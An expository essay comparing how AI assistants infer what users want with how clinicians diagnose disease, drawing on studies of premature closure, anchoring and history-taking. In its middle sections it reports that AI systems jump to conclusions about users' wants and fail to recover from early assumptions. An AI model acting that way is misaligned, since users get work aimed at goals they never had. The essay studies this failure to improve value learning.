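# Preference elicitation as diagnosis: inferring what people want through dialogue

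## What the comparison with diagnosis claims

Value learning means getting a machine to infer people's values from evidence instead of having programmers write them in by hand. It is part of AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* describes a hypothetical AI that learns human values and then tries to act according to them. The practical argument for learning values is that what people care about is too varied and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to write it all down as rules.

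"Values" is a vague word, and most researchers in the field replace it with a narrower one. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the dominant approach in both the theory and practice of alignment is to define values as preferences, an idea that comes from rational choice theory and statistical decision theory. Sotala considers the standard concept of preference insufficient for this purpose. The dispute matters less when one person brings one request. In that case, a preference is a ranking of the possible outcomes, and somebody has to find out what that ranking is.

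Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking them questions or offering them choices. The elicitor is whoever asks and infers, whether a clinician, an interviewer or a machine. In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (2013) explain why elicitation has to be repeated for each user. Their example is a program that advises pregnant women on prenatal tests. It needs probabilities, such as the chance that a test causes a miscarriage, and utilities, which are numbers for how good or bad each outcome would be for the woman. The same probability model works for every user, but utilities differ from woman to woman, so the program has to elicit them from each one.

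The classic way to measure a person's utility for an outcome is to offer her a choice between that outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best possible outcome with probability *c* and the worst one otherwise. Her utility for the outcome is the value of *c* at which she has no preference between the two. Even the simplified version of the program has 22 outcomes, and Chajewska and colleagues call full elicitation long and tedious. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) still describes measuring users' preferences as a fundamental challenge of alignment.

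### The clinical history and the rule behind it

Doctors do something similar when they take a history. A patient comes in with a presenting complaint, the problem that prompted the visit, and the doctor asks when it began, what makes it better or worse, what illnesses and medicines came before, and what runs in the family. Hillen's bachelor's thesis, *The IT Anamnesis*, takes its title from the older medical name for the history. Hillen notes that decades of research have standardised the contents of the history and turned them into flexible protocols. He complains that consultants have no such protocol for finding out what a client needs from a computer system, and he proposes to borrow from the doctors.

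The disease is a hidden state that the clinician has to infer from the patient's reports, examinations and tests. The clinician keeps a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the evidence so far. Each answer makes some of these diseases more likely and others less likely.

Probability theory has an exact rule for this, named after Thomas Bayes. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the new evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis afterwards. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*:

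$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(e \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

The sum underneath runs over every hypothesis on the list, so that the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose that of 100 patients with a certain chest pain, 20 have heart disease and 80 have a strained muscle. The pain comes on with climbing stairs and fades with rest in 80% of the heart patients but only 10% of the others. A patient who reports this pattern is one of 24 people, 16 with heart disease and 8 with a strained muscle, so her probability of heart disease rises from one in five to two in three. That posterior becomes the prior for the next question. Under this rule, a disease missing from the list has a prior of zero, and no evidence can raise it.

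*MoBayes* (2026), a design for computer-run medical consultations, implements the whole procedure. A Bayesian module tracks the probabilities and picks the questions, while a language model only phrases the questions and interprets the replies. The program can't name a disease during the first few turns, a number set in advance, because the early posteriors still mostly reflect the prior. After that, it names the most probable disease as soon as that disease's probability reaches a threshold, or abstains if the questions run out first.

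### Ana's request

Ana asks an AI assistant to find her a better-paid job. She may want the money, or she may want recognition and see salary as the way companies show it. Or she may want to get away from her manager, in which case better pay is a respectable reason to leave. Any of these wants could lead her to make the same request, so the request is weak evidence of which one she has, even though it sounds clear.

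Her case lines up with the clinic as follows.

| In the clinic | In preference elicitation | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting complaint | Opening request | "Find me a better-paid job" |
| Symptom | Stated wish | She would like a more senior title; she would rather not stay in her present team |
| Disease | Underlying want | Money, recognition, or distance from her manager |
| Differential diagnosis | Hypothesis set | All three, each with a probability |
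| Test | Question | "Would you stay if your employer matched the salary?" |
| Treatment | Action | Applying elsewhere, seeking a promotion, or arranging a transfer |

Suppose the assistant assumes Ana wants more money and negotiates a raise in her current job. If her manager was the problem, she is now better paid but just as miserable, and the raise makes leaving harder to justify. This is a preference misdiagnosis. The assistant had the facts about salaries and vacancies right but acted on a wrong belief about what Ana wanted.

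Chajewska and colleagues supply a measure for the damage, which they call utility loss. Take the plan that is best by the person's true utilities, and take the plan the elicitor actually chose. Score both by the true utilities and subtract:

$$\text{loss} = EU_{\text{true}}(\text{best plan}) - EU_{\text{true}}(\text{chosen plan})$$

Here *EU* stands for expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. A wrong belief does no harm if it leads to the right plan anyway. If one vacancy offered Ana more money, a better title and a different boss, the assistant could be wrong about her motives and still recommend the right job. The same is true in medicine when two candidate diseases call for the same pills.

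### The argument

The comparison amounts to an argument with four premises.

1. What a person wants is partly hidden, and the person's words and choices are evidence of it.
2. Inferring it by dialogue has the structure of diagnosis.
3. Trained clinicians err at such work in predictable ways.
4. Machine elicitors make corresponding errors that present methods do not fully prevent.

The conclusion is that value-learning methods should be judged by how they form hypotheses, weigh late evidence and decide to stop.

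Librarians worked out much of the case for hidden wants before computer scientists needed it. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), Taylor used taped interviews with specialist librarians to describe four levels of a reader's need. The need begins as a vague dissatisfaction that the reader may not be able to put into words. It becomes a conscious but rambling description, then a formal statement, and finally a "compromised" question, which the reader has recast to suit what the library's files can deliver. A skilled librarian works back from the compromised question towards the need behind it. Ana's request looks compromised in the same way, because job sites sort vacancies by salary but not by how pleasant the manager is.

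In *Reference Communication* (1996), Naismith compared the librarian's interview with the doctor's. In both, a professional with little time has to establish needs that the person may "obscure, hide, omit, or have difficulty expressing". Ana, for example, may know that her manager is the problem and prefer not to say so, or she may not have worked it out yet. Formal models in alignment usually assume the first situation, which is easier. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that in an assistance game, a model in which person and machine share a goal, the person knows the goal and the machine has to learn it. A more awkward possibility is that Ana has no settled want until somebody asks.

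The claim about structure has good support, since researchers already use the same formal tools on both problems. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) tested one training method on both kinds of task. In one task, a language model estimates a hidden list of preference weights by asking a simulated user to compare items. In another, it questions a simulated user about a clinical case and scores a finite set of possible answers. The method beat ordinary reinforcement learning on both.

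The elicitor's available moves also match the doctor's. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026), a model playing the doctor can question the patient, order a test or give its diagnosis at each turn. *PrefDisco* (2025) treats a user's preference profile as unobserved and has the model refine its estimate each time it asks about an attribute, such as how much jargon the user will tolerate. Chajewska and colleagues offer a closer parallel. They group the utilities of earlier users into a few types and use yes-or-no questions to place each new user in one of them, much as a doctor assigns a patient to a known disease.

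The shared mathematics shows little, though, because any inference from a series of noisy answers has this form. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) applies it to a teacher who wants to know which skills a new pupil lacks, but that is no reason to judge AI by the standards of a maths quiz. Medicine is a useful comparison because it has a long record of how skilled people go wrong at the task.

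Two diagnostic errors are especially well known. Premature closure means no longer considering reasonable alternatives after reaching a first conclusion. Anchoring means giving early information too much weight and adjusting too little to what comes later. An assistant that read Ana's first message and went straight to the salary listings would show premature closure. If it asked questions, heard about the manager twice and still ranked every vacancy by pay, it would be anchoring. Clinicians make these errors because of how human memory and attention work. A language model acquires its habits differently, so the similarity is only in behaviour. A remedy that helps doctors may not help a machine, and each one would need to be tested.

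People who build AI systems worry that the systems do behave this way. In *Humility by Design*, a profile published by Schmidt Sciences, which funds his work, Hadfield-Menell says that AI systems "jump to conclusions about what you want and then follow through". He adds that the result feels like progress until the user looks at the details and finds that it was not what they wanted. This is his impression, and he gives no numbers. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the profile, which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, is more specific. It cites earlier work in which language models made confident assumptions early in a conversation and failed to recover from them, and it attributes this to a single cause, that the models do not reliably keep track of their uncertainty about what the user wants. The

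system it proposes works like a differential diagnosis. It lists candidate goals, adds and removes some as the conversation goes on, and ranks the rest.

Medical researchers have begun to apply the clinical term "premature closure" to machines. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 medical exam questions and found that five leading models still picked an answer 55–81% of the time. Those questions concerned medical facts, so applying the result to what people want requires a further inference.

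An assistant should not always ask more questions. Under OpenAI's rule for its own models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, trivial questions waste the user's time. The assistant should typically attempt the task and mention what further information would help, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the request is too unclear to act on. If the assistant guesses that Ana wants a list of vacancies sorted by salary, she can correct it in a sentence. Sending her resignation letter would be much harder to undo. So an early guess counts as premature closure only when the alternatives were still reasonable and the stakes justified checking them.

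A score for results does not measure everything the conclusion requires. Tiwari, for example, evaluates GUIDE by the regret of its investment recommendations, meaning how far they fall short of the best available for that user. This is a sensible measure, but an assistant could do well on it just because of who its users happen to be. If most people who ask for a better-paid job do want money, a system that never considers any other motive will score well on average, but it will fail someone like Ana if her trouble is her manager. Examining which hypotheses the system formed would show that it never considered other motives.

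### Earlier versions of the comparison

The nearest precedent comes from medicine. In *Patients' Preferences Matter* (2012), a report for the King's Fund, a British health charity, Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn argue that a doctor must make two diagnoses. They write the usual view, that treatment depends on the diagnosis, as *T = f(D)*. They replace it with *T = f(D<sub>M</sub>, D<sub>P</sub>)*, where *D<sub>M</sub>* is the medical diagnosis and *D<sub>P</sub>* is the preference diagnosis, the doctor's inference of what the patient would choose if fully informed. In a shorter *BMJ* article, *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (2012), they extend the comparison to method, saying that the doctor should start with a provisional preference diagnosis, based on data about similar patients, and refine it in conversation.

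The outline of most of the table above comes from earlier work on doctors, which does not discuss machines. Google Research's *Towards better health conversations* likens an AI that asks before it answers to a health professional who uses questions to discover a person's goals, but it discusses only the value of asking. No published work appears to combine all four premises into an argument about value learning, so that argument is an inference from the separate pieces.

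The precedent also shows that the comparison is weakest when it comes to detecting errors. A pathologist can examine the tissue after an operation and find that there was never any cancer, but no laboratory test can show that a doctor was wrong about what the patient wanted. Mulley and colleagues call preference misdiagnosis "silent" because it generally goes unnoticed, even by the doctor who made it.

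## How clinicians reason from a patient's story to a diagnosis

Most doctors start thinking about possible diseases before they have collected all the facts about a patient. In the 1970s, researchers asked physicians and medical students to think aloud while interviewing people playing patients. The physicians formed a few hypotheses early and used them to decide what to ask next, which psychologists call hypothetico-deductive reasoning. The classic account of this research is *Medical Problem Solving* (1978), by Elstein, Shulman and Sprafka.

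Elstein and Schwarz (2002), in *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, describe the process as a guided search. Each hypothesis predicts other findings, and the doctor looks for them. For example, heart failure usually makes breathlessness worse when a patient lies flat, so the doctor asks a breathless man how many pillows he sleeps on. The doctor weighs the answer, drops explanations that no longer fit and, ideally, adds better ones.

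Without any hypotheses, the doctor would have little reason to prefer one question to another. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* points out that deciding what information to collect is part of the reasoning, although people outside medicine may not recognise this. Asking more questions does not guarantee a better diagnosis. Elstein and Schwarz note that a doctor can collect data thoroughly and misread it, or collect very little and read it correctly.

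The 1978 account describes what doctors do, but it doesn't explain why some are better than others. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, medical students used the same method as experts, but the experts had better hypotheses. Doing well on one case also didn't predict doing well on the next, which suggests that diagnostic skill consists largely of knowing about particular diseases. If the same holds for preference elicitation, a good questioning procedure won't be enough for an elicitor that knows little about what people tend to want.

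### Pattern recognition and the two systems

When a case is familiar, experts often skip the testing and recognise, say, a rash on sight. Psychologists disagree about what doctors match the new case to. Some think they compare it with particular patients they have seen before. Others think years of practice have given them a general picture, or prototype, of each disease. Elstein and Schwarz report evidence for both views. The location of a rash affects diagnosis even when it should be irrelevant, as one would expect if doctors were remembering individual patients. But experts are also better at relating scattered findings to an overall concept of the case, which suggests they use something more abstract.

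An illness script is a doctor's organised knowledge of one disease. *Clinical Reasoning in Veterinary Ophthalmology*, a review for vets, lists the usual three parts: the conditions that make the disease possible, the fault in the body, and the consequences. Giant cell arteritis, for example, occurs almost entirely in people over 50. The fault is inflammation of the arteries, and the consequences include headache, a sore scalp, jaw pain on chewing and sometimes loss of sight. A doctor who knows this script may think of the disease on meeting a 70-year-old with a new headache, and can then test that idea by asking about the other symptoms.

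Many researchers now describe this using dual-process theory, which distinguishes two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and analytical. Pattern recognition belongs to System 1 and explicit hypothesis testing to System 2.

Researchers still disagree about where pattern recognition ends and hypothesis testing begins. In 1985 Christine McGuire, quoted in *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, doubted that doctors' early ideas were hypotheses at all. She argued that when a diagnosis comes to mind within moments, it looks more like matching a template. Elstein and Schwarz say that doctors do both. Doctors recognise easy cases and test hypotheses in difficult ones, and which cases are easy depends on the doctor's knowledge. Later work fits this compromise fairly well. *Information theory and diagnostic reasoning in primary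 care* (2026) describes most diagnosis in general practice as intuitive, with some evidence of hypothesis testing in complex cases. In *Which Clinical Reasoning Models Are Used by Physiotherapists, Occupational Therapists*, a 2026 review of physiotherapists and similar professions, 16 of the 19 studies that reported pattern recognition also reported hypothesis testing.

A more practical dispute is whether fast thinking causes the mistakes. Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, warn that blaming System 1 may oversimplify the problem. They gave 88 students eight simulated cases of breathlessness, and the students got 304 of the 704 diagnoses wrong. Poor skills, such as misreading an X-ray, accounted for 24% of the errors, missing knowledge for 16%, and premature closure for 10%. One researcher coded all of the students' written explanations and a second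 checked about a tenth, so these shares depend a good deal on one person's judgment. Still, a student who has never properly learned a disease can't consider it. The resulting error may look like haste, but telling the student to slow down would not help much.

### A three-week headache

A single case best shows the difference between a good and a bad interview. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for testing language models as diagnosticians. One of its cases, taken from a published case report, opens with a patient who has had a headache for about three weeks. The patient has giant cell arteritis, which can permanently blind both eyes if untreated.

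Two model examiners receive the same opening sentence from a patient. In Dialogue A, the examiner asks about scalp tenderness, jaw pain when chewing, and changes in vision. The patient confirms all three, and the examiner makes the right diagnosis. In Dialogue B, the examiner starts from migraine or tension headache, asks only about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and wrongly diagnoses a tension headache. The dialogues are condensed illustrations. Chouayfati and colleagues did not compare models on them, so the dialogues don't show how often models make this mistake.

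A question separates two diseases only if they predict different answers to it. In rough terms, the three diseases predict the following.

| Question | Tension headache | Migraine | Giant cell arteritis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you been under stress? | Often yes | Often yes | Yes or no, as for anyone that age |
| Do relatives get migraines? | Yes or no | Often yes | Yes or no |
| Is your scalp sore to touch? | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often yes |
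| Does chewing make your jaw ache? | Rarely | Rarely | Yes in many patients, but not all |
| Have you had trouble with your sight? | Rarely | Often a passing disturbance | Sometimes lasting loss |

The jaw question does the most work here. The question about sight needs a follow-up, because a plain "yes" could also mean migraine.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that of 1,000 older patients with such a headache, 50 have giant cell arteritis and 950 have tension headaches. In each group 60% are under stress, but chewing hurts 40% of the patients with arteritis and only 2% of the others. Of the 600 patients who report stress, 30 have arteritis, which is the same 5% as among all 1,000. Of the 39 who report jaw pain, 20 have arteritis, or just over half. A "no" to the question about jaw pain is less informative, because 30 of the 961 patients without it, about 3%, still have arteritis. The doctor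 should therefore not rule out arteritis because of one reassuring answer.

The examiner in Dialogue B asked sensible questions for choosing between migraine and tension headache. A family history, for instance, favours migraine. But the examiner wasn't considering arteritis, and none of its questions was likely to lead it to do so.

An assistant could question Ana in the same way, asking what salary she wants, how far she would commute and which industries she likes. She could answer all of these questions easily even if her real aim was to get away from her manager. The assistant would learn far more by asking, "Would you still want to leave if you reported to someone else?"

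Chouayfati and colleagues propose scoring examiners on whether they asked about the symptoms of the true disease, giving more weight to symptoms that are more common in that disease. Dialogue B would score badly. However, the weights don't reflect how common a symptom is in the rival diseases, so an examiner could earn credit for a question that doesn't help tell the diseases apart.

### How much the history contributes

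Doctors often tell students that a careful history gives the diagnosis 80% of the time. *a is for aphorism* traces the saying to *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis* (Hampton, Harrison and colleagues, 1975). In that study, physicians at a weekly outpatient clinic read each new patient's referral letter and noted the general practitioner's diagnosis. They wrote down their own diagnosis after taking the history and again after the physical examination, dividing ten points of confidence among up to three diseases and "don't know". Two months later, the researchers compared these entries with the diagnosis in the patient's records.

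For 66 of the 80 patients analysed (about 82%), the final diagnosis matched the one made after the letter and the history. The physical examination helped in seven cases and laboratory tests in another seven. After the history, the physician had almost no idea what was wrong with eight patients. The examination settled two of these cases and tests settled one, but nobody had found a definite physical cause for the other five by the end.

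The saying slightly overstates the value of the history. In 37 patients the final diagnosis was the same as the referring doctor's, although this count includes four for whom neither doctor reached a firm diagnosis. The clinic physicians therefore often had a good diagnosis to work from before the patient spoke. Hampton and colleagues also judged early diagnoses against the clinic's own later opinion, so an early mistake that nobody noticed would have counted as a success. They left out 40 patients referred for high blood pressure, which had been diagnosed from a physical sign, and warned against applying their result outside non-urgent referrals.

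Other studies found similar figures. When internists recorded their diagnoses at each stage for another 80 outpatients, the history led to the final diagnosis in 61 of them, or 76%. The internists' confidence in the correct diagnosis averaged 7.1 out of 10 after the history, 8.2 after the examination and 9.3 after laboratory tests. In *A study on relative contributions of the history, physical examination and investigations* (2000), from India, the history led to the diagnosis in 77 of 98 patients. However, how often the history leads to the right diagnosis depends on the complaint. *Effect of Supervised Students' Involvement on Diagnostic Accuracy in Hospitalized Medical Patients* cites a study of 243 patients with chest symptoms in which doctors were right after the history only 41% of the time.

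A less famous result from 1975 bears more closely on preferences. After taking the history, physicians correctly predicted how the clinic would manage the patient in only 60 of the 80 cases, fewer than they had diagnosed correctly, which surprised Hampton and colleagues. A diagnosis does not settle what to do next, even before anyone asks what the patient wants.

### What patients get the chance to say

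A history can only contribute what the patient manages to say. In 1984 Beckman and Frankel reported that doctors cut off patients' opening statements after an average of 18 seconds. The patient went back and finished in only one of 52 such visits. Marvel, Epstein and colleagues (1999) note in *Soliciting the Patient's Agenda* that this study covered only 74 visits to one inner-city practice, 81% of them with doctors still in training. Their own study of 264 visits to experienced family physicians had similar results. Patients finished their opening statement in 28% of visits, and doctors who redirected them did so after an average of 23 seconds.

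Marvel and colleagues worried that a doctor might spend a long time investigating what seemed to be the chief complaint when it was only the patient's second most important problem. Patients raised new concerns late in the visit 35% of the time if the doctor had never asked for their concerns, compared with 15% if the doctor had.

Singh Ospina, Phillips and colleagues, in *Eliciting the Patient's Agenda*, analysed 112 recorded consultations. Clinicians invited the patient to explain their concerns in only 40, and interrupted 27 of those patients, after a median of 11 seconds. The patients they didn't interrupt finished in a median of 6 seconds. The two medians are compatible because they describe different patients, although Mohammed and Yeung (2019), in *Physicians Interrupting Patients*, objected that at least half the patients should have finished before 11 seconds. Singh Ospina and colleagues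 suspect that many of the short statements came from patients who had no concerns to report. They cite earlier studies in which patients allowed to talk freely spoke for an average of 92 seconds.

Interruptions can also help. Plug, van Dulmen and colleagues (2022), in *Physicians' and Patients' Interruptions in Clinical Practice*, counted 2,405 interruptions in 84 Dutch consultations and classed 83% as cooperative, meaning that they kept to what the other person was saying. They defined an interruption as overlapping speech, while Marvel and colleagues counted anything that steered the patient before the opening statement was complete. "How long does the pain last?" could be cooperative in the Dutch study and a redirection in the American one. The question stays on the patient's topic, but the doctor may then never hear about the second problem.

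The wording of a question can prompt a patient to mention that second problem. In *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007) had patients list their concerns before seeing the doctor. Twenty family physicians first saw four patients each in their usual way. The researchers then randomly assigned each physician to ask either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something else" in place of "anything else". The study covered 224 patients.

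Asking about "something else" eliminated 78% of the concerns that patients had listed but not had addressed, compared with usual visits. Asking about "anything else" had no detectable effect. Among patients with more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something" and 53% to "anything". A likely reason is that "any" goes naturally with a negative answer, as in "I don't have any pain", while "some" goes with a positive one. Neither question made visits longer or drew out more concerns that were missing from the patients' lists, so "something" seems to have uncovered concerns that already existed. An assistant talking to Ana has no list of her concerns to check against.

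Timing also matters. Robinson, Tate and Heritage (2016), in *Agenda-setting revisited*, examined 407 visits. Doctors asked about additional concerns in only 32% of them. When doctors asked before the end of the history, 11 of 22 patients raised one, compared with 12 of 51 when they asked later. Doctors asked 58 times whether the patient had any *questions*, and this never produced a new medical concern.

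Textbooks on interviewing advise doctors to start with open questions and gradually narrow them. "What brings you in today?" lets the patient choose the subject. "Tell me more about the leg pain" limits the subject but still lets the patient answer freely. "Does it hurt when you climb stairs?" is a closed question that tests a particular hypothesis. A doctor who starts with closed questions can learn only about the diseases they already have in mind. The order needn't be rigid. Some of the doctors Marvel and colleagues recorded followed one concern for a while, then returned to "Anything else?" before moving on to closed questions.

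Medical students also learn to ask about a patient's ideas, concerns and expectations: what the patient thinks is wrong, what worries them about it, and what they hope the doctor will do. Robinson and colleagues give "What do you think is causing your back pain?" as an example of a question about ideas. This part of the history comes closest to preference elicitation. One patient with a headache may want a painkiller, while another with the same headache may want reassurance that it isn't a brain tumour. With Ana, the assistant could ask why she wants a better-paid job now and what she hopes it would change.

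### Why early hypotheses are not the fault

A doctor can form hypotheses early and still keep an open mind. *The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) examined the hypotheses that physicians formed in 119 primary care visits. In 78% of cases they had thought of the correct diagnosis from the chief complaint alone, and the history supplied it in another 16%. The physical examination and urgent laboratory tests contributed little to finding the correct hypothesis but more to ruling out alternatives. Including the right disease among several candidates is easier than picking it out from them, so the 78% overstates how often a doctor could safely have stopped at the chief complaint. It does show that doctors can think of good candidates in the first minute of a consultation.

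This refines the argument's second premise, that inferring wants through dialogue has the structure of diagnosis. That structure includes early guessing, so an assistant that immediately suspects Ana wants more money is doing what a competent doctor does. Its guesses may be worse than a doctor's, since the 1988 figure is for diseases and motives may be harder to infer from an opening request. But it needs some guesses to choose its questions sensibly.

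The examiner in Dialogue B also began with a reasonable guess, since tension headaches and migraines are far more common than giant cell arteritis. Its mistake was to take that guess for granted in every question it asked afterwards. Elstein and Schwarz note that in complex cases the initial set of hypotheses often doesn't include the correct diagnosis, so the doctor has to reformulate the problem as evidence comes in. They add that reformulating is harder because a doctor can quickly become committed to one hypothesis.

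## Premature closure and anchoring in medical diagnosis

Doctors have several terms for what can happen once a first hypothesis takes hold, and they often use them loosely. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), premature closure concerns when a doctor stops considering alternatives. Anchoring, as used in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023), concerns how much weight a doctor gives each finding, so a doctor can anchor on a patient's first sentence and still ask questions for another half hour.

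### One patient, five errors

A 72-year-old man arrives at an emergency department short of breath. He has had heart failure for years, meaning his heart pumps too weakly and fluid can collect in his lungs. This time the cause is a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled to the arteries of the lung. The clot formed in one of his calves, which is now swollen, and he has spent most of the past week in bed. He also has a small, undiagnosed lung tumour, which made a clot more likely. Five doctors could each make a different diagnostic error with him.

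| Error | What the doctor does | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Premature closure | Hears about the heart failure, starts the usual treatment for it and asks nothing more | The doctor drops other explanations while they are still reasonable |
| Anchoring | Learns about the calf and the week in bed, but still thinks a clot very unlikely | Later evidence gets too little weight |
| Confirmation bias | Asks only about missed heart tablets and salty food, and puts the swollen calf down to heart failure | The doctor looks for support for one hypothesis and reads unclear findings in its favour |
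| Satisfaction of search | Orders a scan, finds the clot and doesn't check the rest of the image, which shows the tumour | A correct first finding ends the search for a second |
| Framing | Reads "heart failure, breathless again" in the notes and thinks only of the heart, but would have thought of the lungs if the note had said "breathless" | The way someone presents the problem changes the judgment |

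The accounts of confirmation bias and satisfaction of search follow Prakash, Bihari and colleagues (2017), in *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* defines premature closure more narrowly than Graber and colleagues do, as accepting a first impression without any verification. A doctor who ran one test for heart failure and then stopped would meet Graber and colleagues' definition but not the narrower one.

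A little arithmetic makes anchoring easier to separate from the rest. Bayes' rule has a second form that uses odds. The odds on a hypothesis after some evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio (*LR*), which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. One simple way to represent anchoring is to raise that ratio to a power *w*:

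$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times LR^{\,w}$$

This is Bayes' rule when *w* is 1, but if *w* is lower, the doctor adjusts too little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctor starts with odds of 1 to 9 on a clot, a probability of 10%, and that a swollen calf after a week in bed is nine times as probable with a clot as without one. The odds should rise to 9 to 9, or 50%. A doctor who gives the evidence half its proper weight (*w* = ½) multiplies by 3 instead of 9 and gets 3 to 9, or 25%. In premature closure, the doctor stops asking questions and so may never get the evidence.

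Anchoring and confirmation bias can look the same, since in both cases the doctor keeps the first diagnosis despite evidence against it. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) argue that experiments with vignettes (short written cases) often fail to separate the two. Their example is an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, in which a patient's suggestion of a serious disease influenced doctors' decisions. The suggestion may have acted as an anchor, or it may have given the doctors a hypothesis that they then tried to confirm. The experimenters did not record what the doctors suspected beforehand, so their data can't show which happened.

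Martínez and Martínez propose a design with two factors. The early cue is either neutral, such as "you are the 47th patient today", or points to a disease, and the doctors list their hypotheses either before or after they receive it. The neutral cue may not work well, because the number 47 could pull a numerical estimate up or down but doesn't point to any diagnosis. They also propose recording what doctors ask for, which looks more useful. A doctor with confirmation bias would request tests that could support the suggested disease and neglect tests that could rule out other diseases.

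A machine elicitor produces this kind of record automatically. If Ana's assistant asked her only about salaries, the transcript would suggest confirmation bias. If the assistant asked about her team, heard about the manager and still ranked every vacancy by pay, anchoring would be the better explanation.

Even researchers who define anchoring and premature closure separately can mix them up when measuring them. Prakash and colleagues had two assessors watch recordings of newly qualified doctors treating a computerised mannequin and score each error using two questionnaire items. One item for premature closure was a tendency to "anchor on to salient feature early". The study found that the two errors tended to occur together, but this was partly because that item also measured anchoring.

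### What reviews of known errors found

The belief that premature closure is the leading cognitive cause of misdiagnosis rests largely on a study by Graber and colleagues. They collected 100 diagnostic errors involving internists, who treat general adult illness. The cases came from autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. The researchers read the records and, where possible, interviewed the doctors.

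Graber and colleagues found that nobody was at fault in seven of the 100 cases. In the other 93, they counted 548 contributing factors, about six per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 cases, and system faults, such as poor procedures or communication, contributed to 65, so 46 cases involved both. The most common cognitive problem was faulty synthesis, meaning the doctor put the findings together wrongly. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

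These are errors that somebody noticed, and most were serious. Ninety of the 100 caused injury, and 33 patients died. If a doctor mistook one minor illness for another and the patient got better anyway, there would have been no autopsy and probably no report. The sample also includes no correct diagnoses, so it can't show whether doctors settle on a diagnosis early more often when they are wrong than when they are right. The 74% is a share of these 100 errors, so it doesn't measure how often doctors' reasoning goes wrong in everyday practice.

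In *Cognitive Bias and Diagnostic Errors among Physicians in Japan* (2022), Watari, Tokuda and colleagues asked 130 physicians about the diagnostic error they remembered most vividly. Given a list of ten biases with explanations, 60.0% said anchoring had contributed and 58.5% said premature closure had. They blamed an average of three biases per error. The agreement with Graber and colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems, because the list came from earlier research on the same subject and the most memorable errors tend to be the most painful ones.

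Both studies also depend on people who already knew how the case had ended. *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error* explains that reviewers who know the outcome overestimate how probable the correct diagnosis was at the time. This hindsight bias can make ordinary reasoning look careless.

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, gave 37 physicians eight cases and asked them to pick out the biases in each from a list. Half the cases had an ending that implied the diagnosis was right, and the other half had one that implied it was wrong. The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases when the diagnosis appeared right and 3.45 when it appeared wrong. They also disagreed about which biases were present. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement on any one bias never exceeded 0.044.

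Knowing the outcome also affects how supervisors grade trainees. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, an experiment from June 2023, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners marked the diagnostic decisions in vignettes out of ten. The vignettes came in two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which gave the outcome. Decisions that ended well scored 6.26 on average and decisions that ended badly scored 5.25, close to the failing mark of 5.

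Prakash and colleagues' two assessors did agree well on nearly all of the errors. They had trained together, practised on ten recordings and discussed how each error would appear in each scenario. So people can learn to apply the labels consistently, although two people can also learn to make the same mistake. The finding by Zwaan and colleagues is still a strong reason to doubt the percentages from case reviews. It matters less for studies that count the tests doctors order or compare their diagnoses with an answer fixed in advance, because nobody has to judge the doctors' reasoning.

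### A note at triage

The largest study of this kind, by Ly and colleagues, used records of 108,019 emergency visits to 104 US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had heart failure and were short of breath. Before the doctor sees a patient, a triage nurse writes down a reason for the visit based on what the patient reports. That note mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits. In the rest it gave a more general reason, such as "shortness of breath".

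A pulmonary embolism can also cause breathlessness, and it can be fatal. Ly and colleagues examined whether doctors looked for it less often when the note mentioned heart failure. The figures below are adjusted for age, medical history, vital signs and other recorded factors, and compare patients seen by the same doctor.

| | Note named heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
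| Average time from arrival to that test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctor ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Diagnosis of embolism in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Diagnosis of embolism within 30 days of the visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

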